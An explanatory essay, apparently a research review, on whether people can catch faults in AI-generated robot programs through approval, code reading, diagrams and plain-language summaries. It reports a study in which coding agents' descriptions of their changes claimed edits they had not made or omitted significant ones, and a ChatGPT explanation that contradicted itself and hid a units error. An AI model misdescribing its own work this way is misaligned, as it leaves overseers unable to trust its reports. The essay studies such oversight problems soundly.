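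Experienced users of coding agents partly replace approval with supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users run about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. This may work well for code that the user can restore afterwards, but a robot's motors have already started by the time the user interrupts.

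### A week of reviewing, in invented numbers

Suppose a workplace generates 200 robot programs a week, and ten of them (5%) are hazardous. A reviewer catches 60% of the hazardous programs and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, and the detection rate is rather generous.

The reviewer stops six of the ten hazardous programs, and the other four run. The reviewer also stops 19 of the 190 sound programs, so only six of the 25 stopped programs, or 24%, are hazardous. At four minutes per program, reviewing all 200 takes 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours a week.

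Now suppose the model improves and writes fewer hazardous programs, while the reviewer's performance stays the same.

| Hazardous share | Hazardous programs a week | Caught | Run | Share of stopped programs that are hazardous | Review time per hazardous program caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 24% | 2.2 hours |
| 1% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 6% | 11 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 111 hours |

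The weekly workload is 13 hours in every row. In the last row, the reviewer catches a hazardous program about once every eight weeks and stops roughly 170 programs in that time, nearly all of them sound. Colleagues waiting for their robots will complain about those stops, and the reviewer will have caught few hazardous programs to justify them.

However, the reviewer's performance will probably change. If 1% of programs are hazardous, a reviewer who becomes more reluctant to stop programs might catch 40% of the hazardous ones and stop 4% of the sound ones. This reviewer would stop about nine programs a week instead of 21, and a larger share of the stops would be justified, but 1.2 hazardous programs would run each week instead of 0.8.

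Even so, the workplace is safer than it was at the start. When 5% of programs were hazardous and somebody checked every program, four hazardous programs ran each week. With 1% hazardous and no reviewer, two would run. Better programs can therefore improve safety more than a tired reviewer can, unless people respond by letting the robot work faster or closer to them.

### New code in the middle of a task

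These sums are based on each task having one program, which the reviewer can read before the robot starts. *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas, 2024) describes RoboRepair, a system that writes more code during the task. A language model first writes a simple program that assumes nothing will go wrong. If a command fails or a person interrupts, the system gives the model the request, the earlier program, its execution trace and the error or interruption. The model then writes a recovery program, and the robot continues from where it is.

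In one example, a robot has to collect expense reports from every office and take them to the mail room. It delivers John's report and is picking up Danny's when Danny interrupts to say that he will send it later. The recovery program deals first with the report that the robot may be holding:

```
if prior_st["was_holding"] is "expense report":
    place("expense report")
```

`prior_st` is a record of the interrupted run, including where the robot went and what it was holding. These two lines should put Danny's report back before the program collects reports from the offices the robot hasn't visited. Putting the report down is right only if the robot is still in Danny's office, so a reviewer has to read the trace and Danny's message as well as the code.

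The first line also contains a mistake. In Python, `is` tests whether two values are the same object in memory, while `==` tests whether the words match. The condition can therefore be false even when the robot is holding Danny's report. The robot would then take the report to the next office and be unable to pick up another. Schlesinger and colleagues present the program as returning the report, and a hurried reader who read the line as plain English would probably agree.

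RoboRepair runs the recovery program without human approval. If approval were required, the robot would stand in Danny's office until a reviewer noticed the request and read the code. In another of the researchers' eleven benchmark tasks, the robot has to ask several people if they want to go for a walk. The first person doesn't answer and the robot can't reach the second, so this one errand could need three programs. At four minutes each, reviewing them would take twelve minutes. Waiting can also be dangerous if the robot stops while holding a hot pan.

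A robot can handle some failures without new code. RoboRepair's prompt lists the errors that each command can produce and gives examples of code that handles them, so the model can include code for a locked door in its first program. This makes the program longer, but a reviewer can read the locked-door code before the robot sets off.

ALRM, a system from Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues, writes new code even when nothing has failed. Its planner chooses a small subtask and waits for the result before choosing the next. Another part writes a program for each subtask and runs it immediately. To throw away a lemon and a peach, the system might write one program to list the objects on the table, one to move the lemon and one to move the peach. If each of the 200 weekly tasks in the invented example needed three programs, reviewing them would take 40 hours a week.

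ALRM can also call one command at a time instead of writing a program. Moving each fruit could then take four calls: work out a grip, pick up the fruit, find the bin and let go. For two fruits, a reviewer would get eight small requests that all look harmless, much like the permission requests from coding agents. In either mode, as in Google's tutorial, the reviewer can't read the whole plan in advance.

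### Ways to make the work manageable

The most obvious way to save time is to review only new or changed programs. Suppose 150 of the 200 programs are exact copies of approved ones, and all ten hazardous programs are among the other 50. The reviewer's work falls from 13 hours to less than three and a half. Faults are also no longer rare, because one in five of the reviewed programs is hazardous, and 60% of the stops are justified instead of 24%.

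No experiment seems to have tested whether busy reviewers catch faults in robot programs. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. However, more careful people may simply be more inclined to use such comparisons. Inspection before execution also relies on an approved program staying safe, but the same program can become hazardous when somebody moves a table.

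A reviewer could also approve a reusable skill once and then let programs call it without further review. The system in *SkillComposer* builds skills from sequences of commands that recur in earlier programs, but it relearns them after every accepted request, so a skill may change after someone approves it. At present, a language model and a validator accept the programs, not a person. Developers would have to freeze a skill's code for a single approval to be useful. They would also have to limit its parameters, since a feeding movement that is safe at one speed may not be safe at another.

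People tend to make standing permissions too broad. Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules allow practically any command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such rules increase what an agent can do unseen. It also describes systems in which the user approves a plan instead of every step. On a robot, someone could approve the rooms and objects for an errand and let recovery programs run within those limits, if software enforced them.

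Some indirect evidence supports rotating reviewers. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews studies in which people became worse at noticing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watched, which is a reason for short shifts. But Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that this decline may not occur among professionals who read mammograms, perhaps because the work matters to them. Even a fresh reviewer will also encounter very few faults.

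Having two people read each program would probably catch more of the hazardous ones. If each caught 60% of them and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. But review time would double, and if either person could stop a program, they would stop 19% of the sound ones. Their mistakes would also probably be related, because two people without the library's documentation will tend to miss the same reversed axis.

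Cymek tested paired inspection with images that rarely contained a target. Pairs found more targets than people working alone. Second inspectors searched for significantly less time when they could see the first inspectors' marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they couldn't. A second reviewer of robot code should therefore probably decide before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

Managers could also mix programs with known faults into reviewers' work, as airports do when they project images of weapons into scans of real luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for rare letters and mixed in extra trials that always contained one. After each extra trial, participants saw where the letter was. In one experiment, the extra trials raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.0% to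 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, they didn't help people find a type of target that never appeared in the extra trials. Inserting programs with reversed axes might therefore not help reviewers notice missing stop commands.

Inserting faults doesn't always improve people's judgment. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared the usual two readers with a single reader who saw many extra images containing targets, keeping the workload equal. In their more realistic experiment, the single-reader method found more targets but also produced more false alarms. They saw no convincing improvement in telling images with targets from those without, and they recommended against a clinical trial.

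The extra material also takes time to review. In those two experiments by Becker and colleagues, a quarter of the trials were inserted. At that proportion, a reviewer with 200 real programs a week would have about 67 extra programs to read, which would take another four and a half hours. The software would also have to prevent inserted programs from ever running, even if the reviewer approved them.

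In return, the workplace could estimate its own detection rate, which it can't do from approvals alone. It would need to insert many faults. If a reviewer found 12 of 20 inserted faults, the measured rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%.

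## What have studies of end users programming robots measured?

Beginners may never open the program, in which case there is no check for fatigue or habit to weaken. Several research groups have watched beginners program robots with help from a language model. They studied whether people could finish a task and whether they liked the tool, not how many faulty programs they would stop. Their records still give some idea of what beginners look at and how they learn that something is wrong.

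### The people, the robots and the screens

Karli, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe Alchemist, a system in which a user chats with GPT-4 and the model writes Python code for a robot arm. Five young scientists from biology, chemistry and biophysics tried it, along with five graduate students in robotics. They had to make the arm pick up measuring cylinders and pour the contents into a beaker. The screen shows the chat, a terminal for running programs and a 3D model of the robot. A code editor stays hidden until the user clicks a button, so that beginners don't feel overwhelmed. The chat shows GPT-4's explanation of the code but not the code itself.

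Gargioni and Fogli (2024), in *Integrating ChatGPT with Blockly for End-User Development of Robot Tasks*, doubt that beginners should review code. They point out that the procedure of Vemprala and colleagues relies on the user to understand the generated program and suggest changes. In Gargioni and Fogli's system, the user also describes the task in a chat, but checks the result as blocks that fit together like puzzle pieces.

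Gargioni's doctoral thesis, *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare*, reports two user studies. In one, nine people who work in pharmacy used a system called PRAISE to set up a robot that helps prepare personalised medicines. In the other, twelve people with no background in computing or robotics tried ADMIRABLE, which adds a simulation of the robot. The twelve included a schoolteacher and a surveyor.

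In *Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024), 16 people with limited programming experience created services for Temi, a robot that drives around a building and talks to people. Cocobo turns a conversation into code and draws a flowchart of the code.

In *Robo-Blocks* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the user invents a story about a robot, a model turns the story into a list of goals with hints, and the user, not the model, assembles the program from blocks. Fourteen beginners used the system to program Misty, a small social robot. The results show how people treat a model's advice, but not how well they review a finished program.

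| System | Participants | Tasks | What they could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemist | 5 life scientists, 5 robotics students | An arm pours from cylinders into a beaker | Code in a hidden editor, explanations, a 3D view |
| PRAISE | 9 people working in pharmacy | Set up mixing, packaging and storage, with no robot moving | A summary in the chat, three blocks with settings |
| ADMIRABLE | 12 people from other fields | A small arm moves flasks and test tubes | A summary in the chat, blocks, a simulation |
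| Cocobo | 16 people with limited programming experience | A robot patrols an office and guides visitors | A list of requirements, an explanation, a flowchart |
| Robo-Blocks | 14 beginners | A robot speaks, gestures and changes expression | Goals and hints, their own blocks, a simulation |

### Who looked at the program

Alchemist provides the only clear comparison, because its users could choose whether to open the code. In the screen recordings, four of the five robotics students used the editor, compared with one of the five scientists. When something went wrong, those four students edited the code themselves, while the scientists asked the model to fix it. One scientist who never opened the editor said troubleshooting would be difficult, "as I lack the confidence to examine the code".

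These numbers are very small. If expertise made no difference and five of the ten people were going to open the editor anyway, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The terminal could also display code, so people who left the editor closed may still have seen some. But Karli and colleagues observed that novices tended to avoid both viewing and editing code, and participants' interview comments fit this.

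Gargioni tested two systems, and neither let users choose whether to look at the blocks. PRAISE opened its blocks automatically after the chat, and the instructions told participants to check that all the details were right. The ADMIRABLE instructions also told them to look at the blocks. Everyone therefore looked, so we can't tell how many would have done so at work without being asked.

People can also look at a program without checking it. Two of the twelve ADMIRABLE participants accepted the chat's suggestions without fully checking them, and said the system knew more than they did. Others were more careful. One thought a program seemed correct but wanted to see it in the simulator before running it.

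Ge and colleagues collected participants' opinions of Cocobo's flowchart but did not count how often they consulted it. Twelve of the 16 participants found it intuitive, and three found it hard to follow without basic programming knowledge. One participant praised its detail but complained that they couldn't see what had changed after an update. This is a serious problem for a reviewer who has approved one version and needs to judge the next. Cocobo also lets users select boxes in the flowchart and ask the model about them, but only four participants used this feature.

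Robo-Blocks has the most detailed logs. Eleven of the 14 participants opened at least one hint while programming, and eight opened several in a row before placing any blocks. Sato and colleagues classed two participants as dependent on the hints. One of them read a hint, added the blocks it suggested, and repeated this until the program was finished. Someone who works this way sees every block but mostly uses the ones the model chose.

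### How errors came to light

In the Alchemist study, people seem to have found most errors by running their programs. Karli and colleagues counted nine errors in each group. Eight of the ten participants had at least one error, and seven of those eight had a type that Python reports when the program runs, so they could learn of it without reading any code.

The eighth person, a scientist, had a single error, a wrong fact in the program, and asked the model to correct it. This was the only scientist who opened the editor, but the published table doesn't show whether reading the code exposed the mistake.

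Some problems came from outside the generated code. One scientist said the robot kept knocking things over. The researchers attribute this person's difficulties to the vision and motion-planning software, so reading the generated program would not have prevented them.

The PRAISE participants never ran a program on a robot, so everything they noticed came before execution. In the clearest case, three people named their mixing action "Mixing", and the chat then confirmed that it would use the Mixing action for the Mixing step. They saw that the name was ambiguous and checked a side panel to see how the system had interpreted it. The interpretation was correct, so they were right to accept the program.

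Gargioni counted errors and retries together when evaluating ADMIRABLE. Twelve participants did five tasks each and made 47 errors or retries in total, 22 of them in the fourth task. In that task, they had to build a program from blocks without the chat. The program had to make the arm pick up a test tube, then shake it if an operator gave a signal and rotate it otherwise. Gargioni attributes the errors and retries to the difficulty of conditions and multi-step reasoning. But the second task also contained a condition, which participants described in the chat, and they made only eight errors or retries in that task. Having to build the program themselves may therefore have contributed to the higher count in the fourth task.

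The count doesn't separate a mistake that someone spotted in the blocks from one that appeared in the simulator. In interviews, most participants said the simulation helped them find errors, but one called it "quite useless" because the blocks already showed enough.

Cocobo's users could send a program to the robot at any time, and it ran immediately. Many found that the system still didn't do what they wanted after they had reworded a request several times. Ge and colleagues don't say whether users discovered this from the flowchart or from the robot. For a robot that drives to a meeting room and introduces itself, running the program is the obvious way to check it.

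Robo-Blocks offers the best example of people finding a fault before the robot moved. Some hints recommended things that the robot, Misty, couldn't do, so four participants couldn't program a goal. One wanted the robot to do something every hour and got a hint to use a timer block, which didn't exist. Participants searched folder after folder for missing blocks, which took time and annoyed them, but the impossible step never got into the program.

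Some participants in the Robo-Blocks study went back to the hints when their program didn't run as they had imagined, so they had already watched it run in the simulator or on the Misty robot.

### What code, blocks and flowcharts show

A program that moves a robot right until it sees an apple can be drawn as a flowchart. One box contains the question "Is there an apple?" An arrow marked "no" leads to a box that reads "Move right" and then back to the question. An arrow marked "yes" leads to the end.

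A person who has never programmed can see from this that the robot keeps going round the loop if there is no apple, and may notice that no box tells it to stop. The two lines of Python have the same problems, but a beginner would have to know what `while not` means to find them.

The flowchart is also worse than the code because it shows only "Move right" where the code sets `y=0.1`. Someone reading the code can question whether 0.1 is too fast and which way positive `y` points, but the flowchart gives its reader no reason to question either. If positive `y` means left on that robot, the robot will move left and the flowchart won't reveal the error.

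Cocobo's flowcharts can have this problem because their boxes describe each action in words instead of giving the parameters. The flowchart can also differ from the program in other ways, because a language model reads the code and writes a description of the chart, which ordinary software then draws. If the user edits the chart, a model writes new code from it. Ge and colleagues used examples in the prompt to make these conversions reliable, but they didn't report how often the chart and the code matched.

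The blocks in Gargioni and Fogli's system are safer in this respect because the software turns the model's answer into blocks and builds the robot's instructions from those same blocks. If a shake block comes before a place block, the robot will shake first. If the model misunderstands the request, the mistake should therefore be visible on the screen, provided it concerns something the blocks display.

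The blocks leave out many details of what the robot will do. Gargioni and Fogli give the example of a robot that tidies a desk by picking up a highlighter, shaking it and placing it in a box, five times over. The blocks show the three steps and the number of repetitions, but not how hard the gripper squeezes, how far the arm reaches down to the highlighter, or the path it follows while shaking. Users enter these details beforehand, when they define the highlighter and the shaking action. The box is a saved point in space, so if someone moves the real box, the block will still read "box" and the arm will let go of the highlighter where the box used to be.

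| | Code | Blocks in ADMIRABLE | Flowchart in Cocobo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Visible to people who can read code | Visible | Visible |
| Branches and loops | Visible to people who can read code | Visible, as "When-Do" and "Repeat" | Visible, as arrows |
| Numbers | Visible if the program sets them | Repetitions visible, grip force and reach stored elsewhere | Described in words |
| Units and directions | Usually only in the documentation | Stored with each object or place | Described in words, if at all |
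| What happens inside a command | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Match with what the robot runs | The robot runs this text | The software builds instructions from the blocks | Depends on a model's translation |

Users may not know what a number on the screen means. Two ADMIRABLE participants asked whether a 2 in the repeat block meant the robot would do the action twice or three times. PRAISE has a slider for mixing speed, and a stored program printed in the thesis gives the speed as 2, with no unit. A pharmacist can guess that 3 is faster than 2, but can't tell from the number whether either speed will splash the ingredients.

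Blocks prevent some errors regardless of the reader's skill, because a user can place only blocks that exist and the software rejects combinations that make no sense. In Python, an invented command such as `set_hourly_alarm()` looks as real as any other until the program runs. With blocks, users discover that a command doesn't exist while they are building the program, as the people who couldn't find a timer did. Blocks don't prevent wrong values, so a user can still choose the wrong flask or box from a menu.

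The tradeoff is a narrower range of programs. Cocobo gives its robot five commands, for waiting for a wake word, moving, speaking, asking a question and detecting a person. ADMIRABLE's chat can handle a condition inside another condition, but nothing more deeply nested. A program like the one that steers a drone around obstacles would need arithmetic on coordinates and angles, and a diagram of it would either be very large or hide the calculation inside a single named box.

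None of the studies compared these representations directly, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge and Sato and colleagues list as a limitation. The evidence so far tentatively suggests that diagrams help beginners with missing steps, wrong order and impossible commands, but help little with wrong speeds, directions and units.

### A high score and an unsafe program

Four of the five studies used the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. A score above 68 counts as better than average.

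| System | Usability score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Alchemist | 56 (scientists), 68.5 (robotics students) | The scientists finished, in about an hour on average |
| Cocobo | 72.3 | Everyone finished, 10 of 16 within the time allowed |
| Robo-Blocks | 73.9 | Four people couldn't program a goal because of a false hint |
| ADMIRABLE | 80.8 | 59 of 60 tasks fully completed |

The questionnaire includes a statement about needing a technical person's support, but none about whether the user could tell a good program from a bad one. A person who accepts every suggestion from the chat may find the tool very easy to use, and will also finish the task if the model is right.

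The score can fall because a user notices problems. The scientist who complained about the robot knocking things over gave Alchemist 12.5. Without that rating, the scientists' average would be about 67 instead of 56. This person also had more errors than any other scientist and would not have felt confident using the system in a laboratory, which seems reasonable.

Low workload is just as hard to interpret. ADMIRABLE's participants rated the effort of each task with a standard questionnaire, and the averages were between 14 and 24 out of 100. These scores might mean that the blocks make checking easy, or that people didn't check much, since approving a program without reading it takes hardly any effort.

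Task completion has a different problem, which is that failed attempts don't count against the user. If a user sends a robot to the wrong room, sees the mistake, corrects the program and succeeds on the next attempt, the researchers record a completed task. But if the user was supposed to inspect the program before it ran, the inspection failed, and if a hot pan or a patient had been in the way, the user might not have had a second attempt.

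The researchers also tried to keep faults out of the programs. Chen and Huang had found that models add needless movements around the `pour` command, so Alchemist attaches a warning to every request that contains the word "pour". Gargioni reports that careful instructions to the model prevented all invented answers in the PRAISE study, and adds that users could find and correct such answers in the blocks. The second claim may be true, but the study couldn't test it because there were no invented answers to find. Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni say in *Preparation of Personalized Medicines through Collaborative Robots* (2025) that the same study demonstrates the validity of their approach. The study does show that people in pharmacy can describe a preparation and change its settings.

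Participants could also get help from experimenters. In the Alchemist study, the experimenter sat behind a divider and could step in after a serious failure or after 45 minutes. Seven of the ten participants took more than 45 minutes in total, so some may have had help. One or two experimenters helped each Robo-Blocks user with the interface, but not with design decisions. An end user at home wouldn't have anyone to ask, and might give up or run the program to see what happens.

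The tasks in these studies were unlikely to hurt anyone. For safety, Karli and colleagues replaced chemicals with beads and glass with plastic. Cocobo's robot gave tours, and Misty told stories and made facial expressions. Such tasks were sensible for early tests of new software, but they gave participants little reason to read the programs carefully, because running a program was a safe way to check it.

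The researchers explain most of the other limits too. Karli and colleagues call their study exploratory and ask for larger experiments. Sato and colleagues stopped recruiting at 14 because new participants were giving similar answers, and left out the robot's sensors to keep the programs simple. Gargioni ran the PRAISE study by video call because few pharmacy workers could travel to the robotics laboratory. The ADMIRABLE study took place in the laboratory during working hours, which partly explains why its participants were young and included no health professionals from the intended group.

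The five studies involved 61 people in total. They are reasonable evidence that beginners can get a robot to do simple things by describing them, but weak evidence about code inspection. The most relevant result, that four of five scientists left the code editor closed, comes from the smallest group in any of the studies.

These researchers might be able to collect better evidence with their existing laboratory setups. They already record screens, and some log every click. They could save the program each time a user presses the run button, test it afterwards in simulation, and count how many faulty programs users corrected before running them and how many they sent to the robot. Planting a few faults would make the count more reliable, as long as the software blocked the dangerous ones.

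## Do plain-language summaries let non-programmers check a program?

Several of the systems that beginners tried also described the program in words, so that people could check it without reading code. Such a summary can mislead a reviewer if it doesn't match the program. Even when the summary is accurate, the reviewer may overlook the fault it describes. Developers have a good remedy for inaccurate summaries but only partial remedies for overlooked faults.

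### Free descriptions and fixed rules

The simplest method is to ask a language model to describe the code. For the apple program, the model might write, "The robot moves right until it sees the apple, then stops." This summary is easy to read, but the program has no command to stop.

The alternative is ordinary software that translates each command into a set phrase. Developers write the phrases once, and the software fills in the parameters. The apple program might become:

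1. Repeat step 2 as long as the camera detects no "apple".
2. Set the speed to 0 m/s along x, 0.1 m/s along y and 0 m/s along z.

This version adds nothing that isn't in the code, but the reader has to work out that the robot moves right and is meant to find an apple.

Most work on explaining code with fixed rules concerns database queries, which are usually written in a language called SQL. *SQLucid* (2024) describes a system that turns an English question into a query and then explains the query step by step. The system uses a method from *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). This method splits the query into clauses and translates each one according to SQL's grammar, so the same query always gets the same explanation.

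A set phrase can also be wrong. If a developer writes "move right" for a positive `y` on a robot that moves left when `y` is positive, every summary that uses the phrase will contain the mistake. But an engineer can find that mistake by testing the command once, whereas a model that writes its own descriptions can make a new mistake in each one.

A study of coding agents gives some idea of how often models misdescribe code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 code changes that five agents had submitted with descriptions. Their software flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as clear mismatches, with rates from 0.4% to 8.7% depending on the agent. The true rate is probably higher, since the software found only 55% of the mismatches in a sample that people had checked. The software also relied on clues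 such as the length of the description and the file types it mentioned, so it couldn't have noticed a false statement about a robot's speed.

The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones. With the first fault, someone reading a summary of robot code might believe that the robot turns off the stove when no line of code does so. With the second, they might not learn that the new version no longer checks for obstacles.

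A summary can omit details because it is shorter than the code, even when the model has understood the code. In *NaturalEdit*, Tang, Meininger and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise code, revise the summary to include a requested change, and rewrite the code to match. This worked about two percentage points less often, on average, than changing the code directly. Most of the errors arose when the summary dropped or simplified details such as boundary conditions, which determine exactly where a rule starts or stops applying. A reviewer of a robot program needs details of this kind, such as "only if the gripper is empty".

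Summaries generated by fixed rules keep these details, but they can be long and hard to follow. The drone program's summary would be about twenty sentences long, and "five times the cosine of the heading" is no clearer to a non-programmer than the code. *SQLucid* notes that step-by-step explanations may not suit programs based on linear algebra. Precise statements can confuse people even when they contain little mathematics. *STL* (2023) reports that people struggled to interpret rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and when, and that experts overestimated how easy such rules are to understand.

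### The basketball program and its explanation

Vemprala and colleagues asked ChatGPT to control a robot that moves around a basketball court with its camera pointing up. Someone throws a ball into the air, and the robot has to be where it lands. ChatGPT's program looks for the largest orange area in the camera image and takes its centre as the position of the ball. It then sets the robot's speed. With shorter names, the main lines are:

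```
ball_x, ball_y = ball_center
rx, ry = get_location()
move_by_velocity((ball_x - rx) * 0.5, (ball_y - ry) * 0.5)
```

ChatGPT explained that the robot moves towards the ball "at a constant velocity". In the next sentence it wrote that the velocity is proportional to the distance between them, so the robot "will move faster as it gets closer to the ball".

These statements contradict one another. A speed proportional to distance isn't constant, and it falls as the distance shrinks. With the factor of 0.5, a difference of 4 gives a speed of 2, and a difference of 1 gives a speed of 0.5. If the code calculated the real distance to the ball, the robot would slow down as it approached.

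But the code doesn't calculate that distance. The ball's position is in pixels, counted from a corner of the camera image, while `get_location` returns the robot's position on the court. Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, the court's coordinates are in metres, and the robot is at (2, 1) with the ball directly overhead. The ball appears in the middle of the image, at (320, 240). The robot should stay more or less where it is, but the program calculates

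(320 − 2) × 0.5 = 159 and (240 − 1) × 0.5 = 119.5.

If these speeds are in metres per second, the program commands the robot to move at about 199 metres per second, more than half the speed of sound. As long as the ball stayed in the middle of the image, the calculated difference would reach zero only at (320, 240) on the ground, hundreds of metres outside the court.

A non-programmer who read the explanation carefully could notice the contradiction and reasonably reject the program. That would be the right decision, but the contradiction has nothing to do with the pixels. If the user complained about the contradiction, ChatGPT might write a consistent explanation in which the robot slows down near the ball, which would remove the warning sign without fixing the fault.

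ChatGPT's explanation leaves out several other things that a reviewer would want to know:

- The loop never ends, even after the ball has landed.
- The robot follows the ball's current position and doesn't predict where it will land.
- Any large orange object, such as a player's shirt, could pass for the ball.
- If the ball leaves the camera's view, the program sends no new command, and the library's description doesn't make clear whether the robot then keeps its last speed.
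- The program has no speed limit. The researchers had told ChatGPT to assume that the robot could reach any velocity instantly, which is fine for an exercise but not for a real robot.

Fixed rules would have prevented the contradiction, but they might not have revealed that the code subtracts metres from pixels. "Set the speed along x to half of the ball's x minus the robot's x" matches the code and sounds sensible. A reader could see the fault only if the phrase included units, as in "the ball's x in pixels minus the robot's x in metres". To include them, developers would have to record the unit of every value in the library, and the description of `get_location` gives none.

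### What people notice in an accurate description

People with no training can often tell from an accurate description that a database query is wrong. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, recruited 35 people online and gave each 20 questions about tables from Wikipedia. For each question, participants saw descriptions that fixed rules generated from seven possible queries, with the relevant table cells highlighted. They had to pick the correct query or say that none was correct.

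Untrained readers of the summaries were right in 78.4% of cases. In 308 of the 700 cases, all seven queries were wrong, and the published totals imply that readers rejected all seven about 77% of the time. That figure is the closest thing to a detection rate for such readers, though having seven versions to compare may have helped them. Highlighting the cells made them faster but no more accurate.

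A plain-language description of a program can be better evidence that the program is right than a correct result. In one example from the research, someone asks for the last year in which a football team played in a certain league, and the answer is 2004. A correct query finds the latest year in the rows for that league. A faulty one finds the earliest year in which the team did best in a cup competition, which also happens to be 2004. A person who checked only the answer would approve both queries, but the faulty one would give wrong answers once the table changed. Similarly, a robot program meant to fetch the blue cup may always take the second cup from the left, which works only until somebody rearranges the shelf.

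*SQLucid* reports similar success with 30 participants, half of whom had never used SQL. The system's first query was correct in 48% of the tasks. After participants read the steps, looked at the data and made corrections, 85% of the tasks they completed were correct. Those who had never used SQL completed an average of 5.4 of the eight tasks correctly, close to the experts' 5.9.

Participants rated their confidence in the queries at 6.4 out of 7 on average, although 15% of the completed tasks were wrong. They could also see the result of each query and of each step. In a follow-up with eight people, accuracy was 84.3% with the step results and links to the data and 81.6% without them, so most of the benefit may have come from the text. But everyone still saw the final result, which a reviewer of a robot program can't see before the robot moves.

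The results are much less encouraging for more open-ended tasks. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu surveyed marketing and sales professionals who use data at work but don't program. Ten of them read a model's solutions to eight problems, such as finding the best price for a television. They saw a description of the method and its results, but not the code.

Virk and Liu made the test easier than everyday work. They checked every description against the code and corrected any that were wrong. A highlighted note with each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who did best received a $6 bonus on top of $8. Participants also had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings.

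Even so, participants didn't find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some that could have led to bad business decisions. In one task, the model considered only spending levels the company had already tried, and none of the ten participants pointed out that the company could spend more. People found wrong steps more often than missing ones. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays matter.

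Some participants also raised false alarms. One thought the model should have been tested on more data than it was trained on, which is the reverse of normal practice.

A second survey, of 18 people, tested two changes to the descriptions: dividing the method into clearly separated steps, and adding two alternatives to each step, such as a different way of measuring errors. The clearest effect involved an obvious flaw, where the user wanted the best price between $800 and $1,200 but the model tried only $1,000.

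| Description | People who found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps take little effort to provide and seem worth using, but the evidence for them is weak. If the alternatives made no difference and 12 of the 18 people would have found the flaw anyway, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur by chance about one time in eight. The two surveys also showed people different text, because the second used newly generated solutions.

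Participants who were also shown alternatives found more flaws in four of the tasks and fewer in three others. Two people complained that the alternatives were too technical.

Evidence from data analysis applies only partly to robots. Summaries of robot programs should be easier to check, because most people can picture a robot lowering a cup onto a table more easily than they can judge a mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions are from the true values. A robot that reports from the wrong room is also plainly wrong, whereas people can disagree about whether an analysis should include holidays. But a robot program's faults may depend on where the furniture stands, and the survey participants had results to look at, which someone checking a robot program before it runs does not.

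Short errand programs are probably more like database queries. They combine a few commands, each with a clear meaning, so a non-programmer may well notice that a step is wrong. The basketball and drone programs are closer to data analysis, because a reader has to judge whether a method will work.

### Correcting the words instead of the code

Some systems let readers correct mistakes in a summary, then generate new code from the edited version. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built one for spreadsheets. A model turns the user's request into Python, which the user never sees, and fixed rules turn the Python into numbered steps that the user can change.

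In one example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks a language model for each one's average mission length. The model divides an astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. This works for space shuttle flights, whose names begin with those letters, but not for others. The journalist notices some empty cells, reads the step "divided by count 'STS'" and sees what went wrong. Missions are separated by commas, so she changes the step to count the commas and add one.

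The step also reveals errors that the results might not. One astronaut, Joseph Acaba, spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, only one of which has "STS" in its name. His average should be 1,653.5 hours per mission, but the faulty program would give 3,307 because it counts only the STS mission, and that number looks as plausible as any other in the column.

Rules can also translate conventions that confuse beginners. Because Python counts from zero, the software adds one to an item's position before showing it to the user and subtracts one afterwards. A robot system could convert radians to degrees in the same way, showing an angle of 0.52 radians as about 30 degrees.

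Editing one step of a summary may change other parts of the program. When Liu and colleagues fed the unedited steps back to the model, the new code produced the same output as the original about 85% of the time. Current models may do better than the early one they used, but a user who halves a speed in the summary still needs to recheck the other steps. The rules for translating code into steps also covered only part of Python. For a robot, the software should mark any line it can't translate instead of leaving it out.

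The study with 24 participants doesn't show whether editable steps help people find faults, because everyone solved all three tasks with or without the translated steps. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found that explanations helped people identify errors in queries more than they helped people repair them. Help with repair matters less for inspection, since a reviewer can reject a program without knowing how to fix it.

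Tang and colleagues tried to make model-written summaries easier to check by linking each phrase to the lines of code it describes. When users point at a phrase, the software highlights those lines, and after a change it marks the new words in the summary. Twenty experienced developers got 95.0% of their work right with this system and 81.7% with a simpler version. They often used the links to check the summary against the code, which people who can't read code can't do.

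### What the request left open

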